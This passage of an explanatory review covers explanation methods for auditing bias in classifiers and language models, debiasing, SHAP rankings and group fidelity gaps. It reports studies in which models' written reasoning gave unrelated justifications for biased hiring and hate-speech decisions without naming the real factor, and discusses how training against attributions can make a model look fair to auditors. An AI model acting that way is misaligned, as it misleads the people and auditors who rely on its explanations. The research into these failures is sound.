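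The removal test poorly predicted which method would find bias. Taking absolute values of the occlusion scores cut the removal result from 13.16 to 0.79 but slightly improved the correlation. DecompX, a method that traces each token's contribution through the network, had the best removal result on BERT (16.08) but a correlation of only 0.40. Wang and colleagues point out that fidelity tests cover every word in the text while reliance concerns one, and that masking a word is a different change from substituting another group. An explanation can therefore be accurate about a comment as a whole but still be a poor basis for ranking comments by bias.

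Six people also used the explanations to rate, from 1 to 5, how far each of 48 predictions seemed to rest on racial bias. With absolute occlusion scores, their ratings had a correlation of 0.43 with individual unfairness. With Input × Gradient, which multiplies the gradient by the input, the correlation was only 0.12 for the L2 version, although people found it the easiest to interpret, and −0.08 for the averaged version. The sample is too small to rank the methods finely. Still, the results are more hopeful than those of the X-ray experiments, where explanations failed to reveal spurious features that nobody had suspected. The participants here knew they were looking for racial bias.

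### Language models as judges of bias

A developer might prefer to ask a language model whether a prediction was biased. Wang and colleagues compared this approach with gradient scores on 4,000 predictions that Qwen3-4B had made about race-related comments. For the gradient method, they flagged the half of the predictions with the highest L2 scores on identity words.

| Who or what flags the prediction | Predictions flagged | Average unfairness, flagged | Average unfairness, the rest |
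|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 | 2,000 | 5.02 | 0.09 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, asked for a decision | 399 | 4.42 | 2.35 |
| Qwen3-4B, asked for a decision | 86 | 0.065 | 2.59 |

Multiplying the averages by the counts shows that the gradient scores captured about 98% of all the individual unfairness in these predictions, while GPT-OSS-120B's decisions captured about 17%. When Qwen3-4B judged its own answers, it flagged only a few, and those were among the fairest. Another method asked the models to name the five most influential words and flagged a prediction if one of them was an identity word. This worked somewhat better for Qwen3-4B (3.55 against 1.49) but was still far behind the gradient scores.

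The contrast between 5.02 and 0.09 probably makes the gradient look better than it is. Within each group and predicted class, the correlation between being in the flagged half and individual unfairness was 0.194, which is low, though higher than the 0.051 for GPT-OSS-120B's decisions. One possible reason is that a very confident prediction barely changes however the text is edited, so its gradient and its individual unfairness are both close to 0. The gradient scores may then be picking out uncertain predictions as much as biased ones. Flagging the 2,000 least confident predictions would have been a useful control. Both judges are also weak by the standards of late 2026, and a stronger model might do better.

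### Why the scores do not pick the fairest model

If reliance on identity words indicates bias, the model with the lowest average reliance should be the fairest. Wang and colleagues tested this on seven versions of each trained classifier (the ordinary one and six debiased ones) and four versions of each larger model. They ranked the versions by average reliance on identity words in a validation set of 200 to 500 comments, then compared the ranking with average individual unfairness on separate test comments. As a baseline, they ranked the versions by individual unfairness on the same validation comments.

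Some explanation methods did well for some types of bias, but none matched the baseline consistently. For the larger models, the baseline ranked the versions in exactly the right order. It was also better at identifying the fairest version and often required less computation. Neither approach predicted group disparities, such as gaps in error rates, better than chance.

Wang and colleagues suggest that reliance scores can detect biased predictions but fail to identify fairer models because debiasing changes the attributions themselves, so scores from different models are not comparable. In a hypothetical example, model A has reliance scores of 0.2 and 0.4 on two comments, with individual unfairness of 0.02 and 0.04. Model B has scores of 0.05 and 0.10 on the same comments, with individual unfairness of 0.03 and 0.06. Within each model, the prediction with the higher score is more biased.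 But B is less fair than A on both comments, even though its scores are a quarter of A's.

Similarly, doubling the loan model's weights inflated the removal score without changing any decisions. But a difference in scale may not fully explain the result. Wang and colleagues also tried normalizing the attributions, which should help if scale were the only problem, and found that the raw scores worked best. They did not test their suggestion directly.

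### Training a classifier to rely less on identity words

An attribution can also become part of training. Kennedy and colleagues did this in 2020 by adding a penalty to the loss:

total loss = classification loss + α × (sum of squared attributions of the identity words)

The constant α sets the strength of the penalty. With α = 1, the BERT classifier wrongly flagged 10% of the newspaper articles and found 69% of the hate speech. After the identity words were deleted instead, it also wrongly flagged 10% of the articles but found only 60% of the hate speech. The penalty also lowered the share of flagged posts that were hateful from 70% to 64%. The attribution method averages over many possible neighbouring words, so the penalty applies to the effect of "Muslim" on its own, and the classifier can still use "Muslim" in combination with an insult.

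Wang and colleagues tried the same idea with several attribution methods. They chose α by the harmonic mean of accuracy and fairness on validation data, separately for each fairness measure. Across methods, the most consistent benefit was a smaller gap between groups in false negative rates, the share of toxic comments that the classifier misses. Attention and the L2 version of Input × Gradient gave good results overall. For Integrated Gradients they report exact figures for race bias in BERT (in the version that penalizes absolute attributions):

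| Measure of unfairness | Ordinary training | With penalty | Accuracy with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in false negative rates | 8.85 | 2.14 | 77.98% |
| Individual unfairness | 3.64 | 2.98 | 78.37% |
| Gap in accuracy | 1.63 | 3.34 | 78.55% |
| Gap in false positive rates | 1.04 | 3.34 | 78.55% |

Ordinary training had an accuracy of 78.97%, so the penalty lowered accuracy by at most a point. The fall in the false negative gap is large. The fall in individual unfairness is less convincing, because the study elsewhere reports a figure of 3.17 for ordinary BERT, and the difference between the two sets of BERT runs is nearly as large as the claimed improvement. The other two gaps grew. Each row describes models chosen for that measure alone, so a single model may not achieve the best figure in every row.

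These mixed results are no worse than those of conventional debiasing. Training on comments in which the group mentioned was swapped cut BERT's individual unfairness for race from 3.17 to 0.50, but it raised the false negative gap from 10.04 to 18.45 and the false positive gap from 0.50 to 5.88. A classifier that treats "black" and "white" the same can still make more mistakes on comments about one group if people write about the two groups differently.

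Combining the approaches brought individual unfairness for race close to zero. A penalty on Input × Gradient gave 1.473 by itself and less than 0.001 when the researchers also balanced the training data by group and label. The results don't include the accuracy of these combined models, which is needed to interpret the low scores. A classifier would score 0 if it ignored identity words entirely or if it called every comment harmless.

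### Low attribution after training against it

The penalty makes the model harder to audit later because it lowers the attributions that an auditor would inspect. A model can show little reliance on sensitive features and still be biased, so low attribution is weak evidence of fairness, particularly if the developer had a reason to make it low.

To check how serious this is, Wang and colleagues repeated the detection test on BERT models they had trained with various penalties against race bias. Occlusion still identified the more biased predictions, and so did the L2 versions of the gradient, Input × Gradient and DeepLift (a method that compares a network's internal activity with that for a reference input). The correlation between attention and individual unfairness dropped substantially, most of all when the penalty had been on attention. Integrated Gradients also became less useful after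 training with a gradient-based penalty.

So an auditor should prefer an explanation method that the developer didn't train against, and occlusion looks like the safest choice because it measures how the output changes when the word is removed. Explanations could still rank predictions within one model, but the average level of attribution remains a poor guide to how biased that model is. Wang and colleagues also trained these models to be fairer, so their results are weak evidence about a model tuned to look fair.

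In these models, the drop in attribution partly reflected a real drop in individual unfairness. When a fairness constraint reorders a SHAP ranking, the new order may also partly reflect a real change.

Sensitive token reliance also covers only the words on the list. Wang and colleagues cite earlier evidence of prejudice against African-American English in hate speech classifiers, but a comment in that dialect may not name any group, which leaves no identity word to score.

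### Hiring decisions and written reasoning

This problem is worse in job applications, since a résumé rarely states the applicant's race. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave language models résumés from the information technology sector and asked whether to interview the candidate. They changed only the name and pronouns, to suggest that the applicant was Black or white and female or male. Every prompt included one of four instructions not to discriminate.

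When the prompt contained little else, the gaps in interview rates were close to zero. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might supply, such as the company's name, its locations and text about its culture from its careers page. With details about Meta, the racial gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 percentage points, and GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. The largest gap was about 12 points when averaged over the four instructions, and it reached 15 with some single instructions. The gaps always favoured Black over white candidates and women over men. Deleting the passages about diversity from Meta's text made little difference.

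Asking the commercial models for a short written justification removed the gap, and telling them to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back. The prompts did not closely resemble real screening because they contained no detailed job description, but the results show that a model can pass a simple fairness test and still fail a slightly more detailed one.

Newer models have smaller gaps, at least on simpler tests. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave each of 14 models 24,024 pairs of candidates, using real job postings. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured white-sounding names by 2.12 points. Every later model either had no significant racial gap or favoured Black-sounding names, by up to 3.01 points, and GPT-5.4-mini had no significant gap for race or gender. However, Gao and colleagues used only one prompt, and the models Karvonen and Marks tested also looked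 fair until the prompt changed.

The models' written reasoning did not reveal the bias. Karvonen and Marks searched it for keywords and had GPT-4o review it, and found no mention of race or gender. They then examined Claude 4 Sonnet in a setting where it interviewed Black and female candidates 10 to 11 points more often. Its decision changed with the applicant's identity on 63 résumés, and its reasoning never mentioned this. For example, it accepted "Tamika Williams", citing 20 years of increasingly responsible experience, but rejected "Todd Baker", whose résumé was identical, citing an outdated format and a lack of experience at modern technology companies.

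*Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) tested four current language models on hate speech, using 421 sentence templates and seven groups. Two of the models missed hateful statements about women more often than the same statements about other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 points. Giving the models a definition of hate speech that listed sex as a protected characteristic did not close the gap. The model with the larger gap, Hy4 Preview, missed 30 templates about women that it had classified as hateful for at least one other group. In 22 of them, it described the statement about women as personal dislike or denied that it targeted a group, while citing protected status for another group. Either explanation would look reasonable alone and give an auditor little warning, but explanations can help an auditor who has already swapped the group named in the statement, because comparing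 them shows that the model applied different standards.

When Arcuschin and colleagues ran their automated search on Karvonen and Marks's résumés, they found smaller shifts of about 3 to 5 points, again in favour of women and Black candidates. Models also differ in how often they mention identity. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one race-related attribute in 67.5% of its responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. But mentioning an attribute doesn't show that it affected the decision. On loan applications, Grok often noted such details and dismissed them as irrelevant.

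### Editing the model's internal representation

Karvonen and Marks had more success with a method that changes what the model computes. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, its activations, at every layer. The method has three steps:

1. Run the model on simple synthetic texts about, say, Black and white people, and average the activations for each group. The difference between the averages, after rescaling, gives a direction that stands for race.
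2. Find where each group's average lies along that direction, and take the midpoint.
3. When the model reads a résumé, move every activation to the midpoint along that direction and leave the rest of it unchanged.

If the group averages lie at 1 and 3, activations at 2.8 and 1.1 both move to 2. The model then has much less information for telling the groups apart, whatever the prompt contains. Karvonen and Marks did this for race and gender in four open models, and the gaps fell to under 1 point in most settings and below 2.5 points in all.

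The edit also worked when the names were removed and the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network. The researchers compared Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, with Georgetown and Emory. The edit used a direction that came from entirely different texts about race, and it removed most of the gap between the colleges. This is good evidence that the models were inferring race and not just responding to prestige or location. Attributions can't easily provide this kind of evidence, because they describe a decision without changing what produced it.

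It is less clear how widely one such direction applies. In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (2025), a similar edit reduced racial bias in university admissions decisions by 37% to 57% for a Gemma model and by 32% for a LLaMA model, but it could fail when the researchers reworded the prompt or stated the applicant's race outright.

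The edit also has side effects. It lowered the scores of three of Karvonen and Marks's models on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by about 1 point or less, but Gemma-3 12B fell from 73.2% to 69.5%. In the realistic setting, Gemma-3 12B's overall acceptance rate rose from 53.5% to 67.0%. Correcting bias can explain only part of this rise, although Karvonen and Marks regard such changes mainly as bias correction. Raising the less favoured group to the other's level would lift the overall rate by half the gap, or about 6 points for a gap of 12, so the edit must also have made the model more lenient towards everyone.

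## How a fairness constraint changes feature importance in clinical and recidivism models

Doctors may hesitate to rely on a risk model if making it fairer changes its explanations. Anderson and Visweswaran measured this change by training four types of model on three datasets, adding a fairness constraint, and comparing the SHAP rankings of the features before and after. They ranked features by mean absolute SHAP value.

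The smallest dataset covers feverish children aged two or younger at a Pittsburgh hospital, and the models predict urinary tract infection from seven binary features, including race. Researchers had used these data to build UTICalc, a tool that helps doctors estimate the risk of infection without a urine sample, and later analysis found that including race had made the tool racially biased. The COMPAS dataset has nine features and relates to a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The largest dataset has 210 features from the records of 24,468 patients who took anticoagulants for an irregular heartbeat, and the models predict major bleeding within a year.

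The four model types were logistic regression (a weighted sum of features, like the loan model), random forests and XGBoost (both of which combine many decision trees), and neural networks. The constraint was equalized odds between Black and non-Black people.

### Exponentiated gradient reduction

To impose the constraint, Anderson and Visweswaran used an algorithm from Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*. It works with almost any type of model because it leaves the ordinary training procedure alone and runs it repeatedly on reweighted data. The mathematics is a game between two players over the quantity

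L = error rate + Σ_k λ_k × (violation of constraint k − allowed slack)

Each constraint compares one group's rate of positive predictions with everyone's rate, among people with the same true outcome. The number λ_k is a price on breaking constraint k. One player chooses classifiers to make L small, and the other sets the prices, up to a fixed total, to make L large. The game proceeds as follows:

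1. All the prices start equal.
2. The algorithm converts the prices into a cost for each possible prediction on each training example, and trains a classifier to minimise the total cost.
3. It measures how far this classifier violates each constraint and updates the prices exponentially, so that the price of a badly violated constraint rises fast.
4. It repeats the last two steps until neither player could gain more than a small preset amount by departing from the average of their choices so far.

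Suppose the current classifier detects more infections in group A than in group B. The penalty is normally 1 for missing an ill child and 0 for flagging one. If the fairness constraint adds 0.4 to the penalty for flagging an ill child in group A, that child still counts as ill in the next round, but with a weight of 0.6. If it adds 1.3, the penalty for flagging exceeds the penalty for missing, and the algorithm trains the next classifier to label the child healthy. The algorithm can therefore close the detection gap by making the model worse for the group it served better.

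The result is usually a mixture of the classifiers from all the rounds, which makes each prediction with one of them chosen at random. Mixing helps because there may be no single classifier that is both accurate and fair. If one classifier detects 80% of infections in group A and 60% in group B, and another detects 50% and 70%, choosing between them by a coin toss for each prediction detects 65% in both groups on average.

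### Explaining a decision that depends on a random draw

The mixture may give a different answer if it is run again on the same child with the same symptoms, so both the child's overall chance of being flagged and the individual decision need explaining. Because Shapley values are linear, the attribution for the overall chance is the weighted average of the attributions for the mixture's members. The individual decision came from one member, and a parent who asks why the hospital flagged their child presumably wants an explanation of that decision.

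An explanation of a whole mixture of classifiers can differ sharply from an explanation of one member. If being Black adds 0.2 to the score in one classifier and subtracts 0.2 in another, a mixture that uses each half the time gives race an attribution of 0. This is correct for the average, although race affected every decision. Such cancellation could also lower a feature's SHAP ranking even though every classifier in the mixture relies on it. Anderson and Visweswaran do not state whether they explained the whole mixture or one of its members, so their rankings are hard to interpret.

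A hospital that has to justify individual decisions would do better with a single classifier than with a mixture. To find one, Agarwal and colleagues train a classifier for each point on a grid of fixed penalties for fairness violations, and the user picks the best compromise. On test data, this performed much like the mixture. For equalized odds, the grid has two dimensions with two groups but six with four groups, which they consider too computationally demanding. For large networks, the grid also saves memory, as *FIFA* (2022) points out, because the mixture stores all its intermediate models.

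### Disparity and accuracy after the constraint

The constraint greatly reduced the equalized odds gap in the two datasets where that gap was large. The table gives the range across the four model types.

| Dataset | Gap before | Gap after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infection | 0.29–0.54 | 0.03–0.16 | 0.71–0.75 | 0.62–0.65 |
| COMPAS | 0.31–0.40 | 0.03–0.07 | 0.74–0.75 | 0.65–0.74 |
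| Bleeding | 0.002–0.077 | 0.002–0.044 | 0.68–0.99 | 0.68–0.99 |

These figures can be misleading, as the neural network for infections shows. Its recall, the share of infections it detects, fell from 0.53 to 0.01 after mitigation. The published rates imply that 138 of the 387 children in the test set had an infection, and that the network detected 73 of them before mitigation and 2 afterwards, when it flagged only five children. Its accuracy was still 0.64, but a model that flagged nobody would have the same accuracy and would satisfy equalized odds perfectly. The other three models met the constraint reasonably well while detecting 38% to 57% of infections, and Anderson and Visweswaran tried only one mitigation algorithm, so their conclusion that only a network with poor predictive performance could satisfy the constraint is too strong.

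After mitigation, none of the four infection models was clearly more accurate than flagging nobody. In four larger datasets, however, Agarwal and colleagues removed most of the disparity, usually with little loss of accuracy. *Simulating Biases for Interpretable Fairness in Offline and Online Classifiers* (Inácio, Kokkinogenis and colleagues, 2025) compared five approaches on simulated loan applications. When the models trained on all the data at once, exponentiated gradient with equalized odds ranked first for predictive performance in 14 of 16 scenarios.

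The bleeding results deserve caution, even though they show almost no loss of accuracy. Only about 560 patients (2.3%) had a major bleed, but the published rates imply that about half of the 15,959 test records were bleeds. The data most likely contained repeated or synthetic bleeding cases. Near-copies of the same patient in both the training and test sets could explain the accuracies of 0.98 and 0.99.

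### How far the rankings moved

Anderson and Visweswaran compared the rankings by Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, about 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. With n features, and d for the number of places that each feature moves,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

| Model | People | Infection (7 features) | COMPAS (9) | Bleeding (210) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
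| Logistic regression | All | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| | Black | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| | Non-Black | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Random forest | All | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| | Black | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.94 |
| | Non-Black | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| XGBoost | All | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| | Black | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| | Non-Black | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Neural network | All | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| | Black | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
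| | Non-Black | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.76 |

With seven features, a correlation of 0.96 means that two neighbouring features swapped places and nothing else changed. A correlation of 0.61 indicates a much larger change, such as the top feature falling to fifth place and the bottom two swapping.

The paper's significance tests add little to these figures. The null hypothesis was that the rankings before and after mitigation are unrelated. Anderson and Visweswaran marked the two rankings as significantly different when the test failed to reject this hypothesis, but that result means only that there was too little evidence to rule out a correlation of zero. A ranking of only seven features can never provide much evidence.

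The threshold also depends heavily on the number of features. At the 0.01 level, a correlation must exceed about 0.87 with seven features, 0.80 with nine and 0.18 with 210. At the stricter 0.001 level, the threshold for seven features is about 0.95, so any change larger than a swap of two adjacent features counts as a significant difference. The paper labels the random forest's ranking for infections significantly different at a correlation of 0.93, but describes the neural network's ranking for bleeding as stable at a correlation of 0.76 among non-Black patients.

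The correlations are better evidence. They were lowest for the neural network in all three datasets and never fell below 0.89 for logistic regression. Anderson and Visweswaran attribute this to model complexity, which may be right, but their study didn't compare two unconstrained models of the same type trained from different random starts. Logistic regression arrives at nearly the same weights each time, whereas a neural network may not, so some of the reordering could have occurred without any fairness constraint. The random draws in the mixture could also have contributed. Inácio and colleagues, who found that exponentiated gradient spread influence over more features, warn that the method's randomness adds variability.

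The infection and COMPAS networks also lost the most predictive ability. A network that has almost stopped flagging children is a very different model, so a change in its feature ranking is unsurprising.

Rank correlation also ignores the size of the SHAP values. Two features with nearly equal importance can swap places after a negligible change, while a dominant feature can lose most of its importance and still rank first. With 210 features, the correlation depends mostly on features that a doctor would never look at, so it could stay high even if the top five changed.

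### Differences between Black and non-Black patients

The rankings often changed by different amounts in the two groups. For the infection network, the correlation was 0.57 among Black patients and 0.75 among non-Black patients. The ranking changed more for Black patients in three of the four infection models, but more for non-Black patients in all four bleeding models.

Such differences can arise even when the explanations are equally accurate for both groups. Suppose 30% of patients are Black and a linear model gives race (coded 1 for Black patients and 0 for others) a weight of 1. The SHAP value of race is the weight times the difference from the average, so it is 0.7 for each Black patient and −0.3 for each non-Black patient. If fever's SHAP values have an average size of 0.5 in both groups, race ranks above fever for Black patients and below it for non-Black patients. If mitigation then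 halves the weight on race, the sizes for race fall to 0.35 and 0.15. Race now ranks below fever for Black patients too, while the order for non-Black patients stays the same.

### Whether the explanations became less accurate

Anderson and Visweswaran suggest that their results raise questions about whether explanations remain valid after bias mitigation. They did not test how faithfully the explanations matched the models' behavior, so the new feature rankings may simply reflect the changed models. Sztukiewicz, Stępka and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Relationship Between Debiasing and Artifact Removal using Saliency Maps*, found that successfully debiasing image models shifted the models' focus to other parts of the image.

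If mitigation made the SHAP estimates less faithful to the model, their error would increase. This would be unusually easy to check on the infection data, because seven binary features allow only 2⁷ = 128 combinations. A researcher could run all of them through the model, calculate exact Shapley values and compare the estimates with these values. For the larger datasets, a removal test could measure the SHAP ranking against random rankings of the same model's features, which would make the test scores easier to compare between models.

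The closest evidence comes from Brandl, Bugliarello and Chalkidis (2023), in *On the Interplay between Fairness and Explainability*. They trained language classifiers to predict a person's medical occupation from a short biography, and to use the facts of a court case to predict which human rights article a state had violated. They applied five mitigation methods to the biographies and four to the court cases, then scored the explanations by whether the highest-ranked words or paragraphs were enough to predict the right answer.

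| Measure | Biographies, ordinary | Biographies, mitigated | Court cases, ordinary | Court cases, mitigated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity score | 88.5 | 87.3–88.5 | 77.4 | 77.0–78.8 |
| Agreement with human explanations | 52.0 | 45.5–49.4 | 48.8 | 49.2–50.5 |

The fidelity scores barely changed. On the biographies, the explanations agreed less after mitigation with the words that people had marked as important, but a model can use different words from people and still have accurate explanations. The results therefore give no sign that mitigation damages fidelity, but they are only weak evidence that it doesn't. To make the scores comparable, Brandl and colleagues calculated them with a separate reference model instead of testing each explanation against the model it described. Most of the methods also failed to make the classifiers fairer, and on the court cases all four widened the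 performance gap between Eastern European and other states.

In one of their control experiments, they removed all male nurses and psychologists and all female surgeons, dentists and physicians from the training biographies. Most of the mitigated models still relied on gender, and the explanations accurately reflected this by giving large scores to words such as "she" and "he". Only replacing gendered words with neutral ones solved the problem. Fairer predictions also do not guarantee equally good explanations, since *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022) still found fidelity gaps between groups after debiasing the model.

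### Explaining the correction itself

When an explanation changes because the model changed, it makes sense to explain the model's change directly. Nizhnichenkov, Nair and colleagues (2023) trained a second, interpretable classifier to identify the groups of people whose outcomes a mitigation method had altered. *Post-processing fairness with minimal changes* (2024) does something similar with a small decision tree. For the infection network, such a summary would show that dozens of ill children had lost their correct diagnosis, which can't be seen from a rank correlation of 0.61.

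Begley, Schwedes and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability for fair machine learning*, kept the original model and trained a correction to add to it:

fair model = original model + correction

Shapley values are linear, so the attributions for the original model and the correction add up to those for the fair model. This makes it possible to see how the correction changed each feature's contribution. On census data about income, the corrected model used sex and family relationship to counterbalance the effects of marital status and other features. A fairness correction may therefore increase reliance on a sensitive attribute, so a higher rank for race or sex after mitigation does not necessarily mean that the mitigation failed.

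When Begley and colleagues retrained a model to ignore sex, its attribution for sex correctly fell to zero, but more than 98% of its predictions stayed the same. The gap in positive predictions between men and women fell only from 0.193 to 0.184, because the retrained model used marital status and relationship as substitutes for sex.

Training a correction lost little or no accuracy compared with training a fair model from scratch. It also helped avoid the kind of collapse seen in the infection network. Under a strict equalized odds limit of 0.01, an adversarial debiasing method trained from scratch predicted the same outcome for every case, with 75.4% accuracy. The same method trained as a correction reached 83.5%, probably because the original model constrained it.

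Franks and Miroshnikov (2025), in *Explainable post-training bias mitigation with distribution-based fairness metrics*, developed this idea for lenders, who in the United States may not use race or gender in credit decisions and have to tell rejected applicants the reasons. Their corrected model subtracts weighted terms from the original:

f_new(x) = f_old(x) − θ₀ − θ₁w₁(x) − … − θ_m w_m(x)

For any explanation method that is linear in the model and gives a constant no credit, the explanation follows the same formula:

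E(f_new) = E(f_old) − θ₁E(w₁) − … − θ_m E(w_m)

In the loan model from earlier, the applicant's attributions were 0.6 for income and 0.2 for postcode. Suppose the only correction term is the postcode value itself, whose attribution is also 0.2. With θ₁ = 0.5, the corrected model halves the weight on postcode, which reduces the gap in mean scores between the groups from 0.5 to 0.25. The attribution for income stays at 0.6, and the one for postcode falls to 0.2 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. With θ₁ = 1, the gap is 0 and the attributions are 0.6 and 0. The lender can compute explanations for the original model and the correction terms once, then quickly obtain explanations for every level of fairness it wants to consider. The corrected model is deterministic and doesn't use the applicant's group as an input.

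Franks and Miroshnikov tested three kinds of correction term. The simplest are functions of one feature at a time, as in the loan example. For a model made of many decision trees, the correction can instead reweight individual trees or combinations of trees. The terms can also be the original model's Shapley values. In that case the exact explanation may be hard to compute, so they suggest a heuristic that multiplies each feature's old attribution by (1 − θ_i). These attributions add up to the right total, but they may not be the corrected model's true Shapley values, because one feature's old attribution can depend on the values of other features.

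No correction was best on every dataset. Reweighting trees gave some of the best compromises between fairness and predictive performance on the income data, but the worst on the bank marketing data, where only 2,261 of 41,188 people belonged to the protected age group and the method overfitted. Training the correction to stay close to the original model's predictions, rather than to match the true outcomes, largely solved the overfitting. The tests covered demographic parity but not equalized odds, although Franks and Miroshnikov expect that the method can be adapted to it.

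The formula applies to the raw score, before the model converts it to a probability. Any errors in the stored explanations carry over to the result, so a lender would still need to check that the explanations for the original model and the correction terms are faithful.

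## Explanations that are less accurate for some groups

An explanation method can be less accurate for some groups than for others, even when the model it explains treats them equally. Many methods fit a surrogate, a simple model such as a short decision tree that imitates a complicated model's predictions. People then read the surrogate instead of the original. Developers usually summarise its fidelity as the share of cases in which the two models agree.

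Suppose a bank has 1,000 loan applicants, 900 from a majority group and 100 from a minority. The surrogate agrees with the bank's model on 95% of the majority and 80% of the minority. It is wrong about 45 majority applicants and 20 minority applicants, so its overall fidelity is 93.5%. If the minority were 15% of the applicants, overall fidelity would still be 92.8%. A bank that checked only overall fidelity would not see that the surrogate fails to match the model's decision for one in five minority applicants.

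Such errors can also hide discrimination. Suppose the model approves 60% of the majority and 40% of the minority. If the surrogate's errors for the majority cancel out, but its errors for the minority all turn refusals into approvals, the surrogate can approve 60% of both groups and make the model look fair. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues proved in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* that, in general, the surrogate misstates the demographic parity gap by the difference between the two groups' average errors, where errors in opposite directions cancel.

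### Fidelity gaps in four datasets

Balagopalan and colleagues trained a logistic regression and a neural network on each of four datasets. They explained the predictions with LIME, SHAP and two surrogates for the whole model, one of which was a small decision tree. The table shows results for the neural networks, in percentage points of agreement. In the bank example, the groups would differ by 15 points, and the worst group would be 13.5 points below the overall figure.

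| Prediction | Groups | LIME: gap between groups | LIME: worst group's shortfall | Tree: gap between groups | Tree: worst group's shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income | Sex | 20.6 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 1.1 |
| Passing the bar exam | Race (5 groups) | 12.2 | 21.4 | 7.4 | 11.5 |
| Death in intensive care | Sex | 1.4 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| Reoffending | Race (2 groups) | 2.4 | 0.9 | 2.3 | 0.9 |

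The gaps were large on two datasets and small on the others. For logistic regression, LIME's gap between groups never exceeded 2.4 points, possibly because LIME fits linear models and logistic regression is nearly linear.

The group with the worst explanations isn't always a minority. On the income data, LIME's explanations scored 20.6 points lower for one group than for the other, but only 6.9 points below the average. The lower-scoring group must therefore make up about two-thirds of the people, which in this census dataset means men.

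The size of a gap also depends heavily on the measure. For the same income explanations, the gap was only 3.0 points in how well LIME's scores separated the people the network classified as high earners from the rest, and 0.8 points in average error. LIME therefore ranked people much as the network did and barely misstated the network's demographic parity gap, but it put men on the wrong side of the 50% cut-off more often than women.

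SHAP's gaps were zero when it used all the features, but they would be zero even if SHAP credited the wrong features, because SHAP values add up to the model's output by construction. When the researchers limited the explanations to fewer features, gaps appeared for SHAP and grew for LIME. People who receive explanations often see only the top few features, so the limited versions are closer to ordinary use.

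Agreement with the model's decisions is a weak test of fidelity. Suppose that in the earlier loan model, which scores applicants on 2 × income + 1 × postcode, income and postcode are independent and follow bell curves with the same average and spread. A surrogate that approved everyone with above-average income would agree with about 85% of the model's decisions while ignoring postcode.

Balagopalan and colleagues narrowed the gap for neural networks on three of the four datasets by refitting LIME's surrogates with extra weight on the cases the surrogates had got wrong, though gaps of 1 to 2 points remained. Balancing the groups in the decision tree's training data mostly did not help, and in one case it widened the gap considerably.

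Making the model itself fairer cut the tree's gap on the bar exam data from 7.4 points to 0.8, but the gap in how well the surrogate separates cases rose from 5.8 to 7.0. On the intensive care data, using only features that carried almost no information about sex reduced the gaps in agreement to between 0 and 0.6 points, which suggests that group information in the data contributes to them.

How much such gaps harm people is unknown. The researchers simulated a law school admissions officer, and larger fidelity gaps led to larger differences between the officer's accuracy for men and for women. But they assumed how explanations would influence the officer, using figures from user studies of a different task.

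### Stability, consistency and sparsity

In *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) looked for group gaps in more properties. They compared men with women in data on credit risk and student performance, and racial groups in data on reoffending. They explained a logistic regression and a neural network with six methods: LIME, SHAP, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and MAPLE, which, like LIME, fits a simple model around each case.

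| Property | Measure | Significant gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity, logistic regression only | Overlap between the explanation's top five features and the model's five largest weights | 2 of 18 |
| Fidelity, both models | Change in the prediction when noise is added to all features outside the top five | 11 of 36 |
| Stability | Change in the explanation when noise is added to the input | 5 of 36 |
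| Consistency | Difference between repeated explanations of the same input | 1 of 36 |
| Sparsity | Number of features with an attribution above 0.01 | 11 of 36 |

Of the 162 tests, 30 (18.5%) showed a significant gap. The rate was highest for Integrated Gradients (33.3%) and SHAP (29.6%), followed by the plain gradient (22.2%), LIME and SmoothGrad (11.1% each) and MAPLE (3.7%). Seven of the 11 gaps on the noise test of fidelity involved neural networks.

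Chance alone would produce about eight significant results in 162 tests, so some of these gaps are probably real, but it is hard to tell which. Each test compared five averages for one group with five for the other, from five random splits of the data. A test this small cannot give a p-value below 0.008, and a strict correction for 162 tests would require a far lower one.

The fidelity measures have problems too. Both significant gaps on the first measure came from SHAP and Integrated Gradients. These methods' attributions can correctly differ from a linear model's weights, as they did for the loan applicant, so a mismatch is not in itself an error.

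A group can do badly on the second measure because more of its members are borderline cases. In a logistic regression, raising the score by 0.1 moves the probability by about 2.5 percentage points when the score is 0, but by less than half a point when the score is 3. The same noise therefore changes the predictions more for the group with more borderline cases, even if the explanations identify the right features for everyone. A comparison with random rankings would help here too.

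*Gender Bias in Explainability* (Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues, 2025), a much larger test, found gaps far more often. It compared explanations of sentences about men and women, using five language models, six explanation methods and seven quality measures. Of 5,040 combinations, 72.4% showed a significant gap and 54.8% showed a gap of at least 0.2 standard deviations, conventionally a small effect. Comparing many individual sentences can detect much smaller differences than comparing five averages, so the higher rate doesn't mean that explanations became less fair after 2022.

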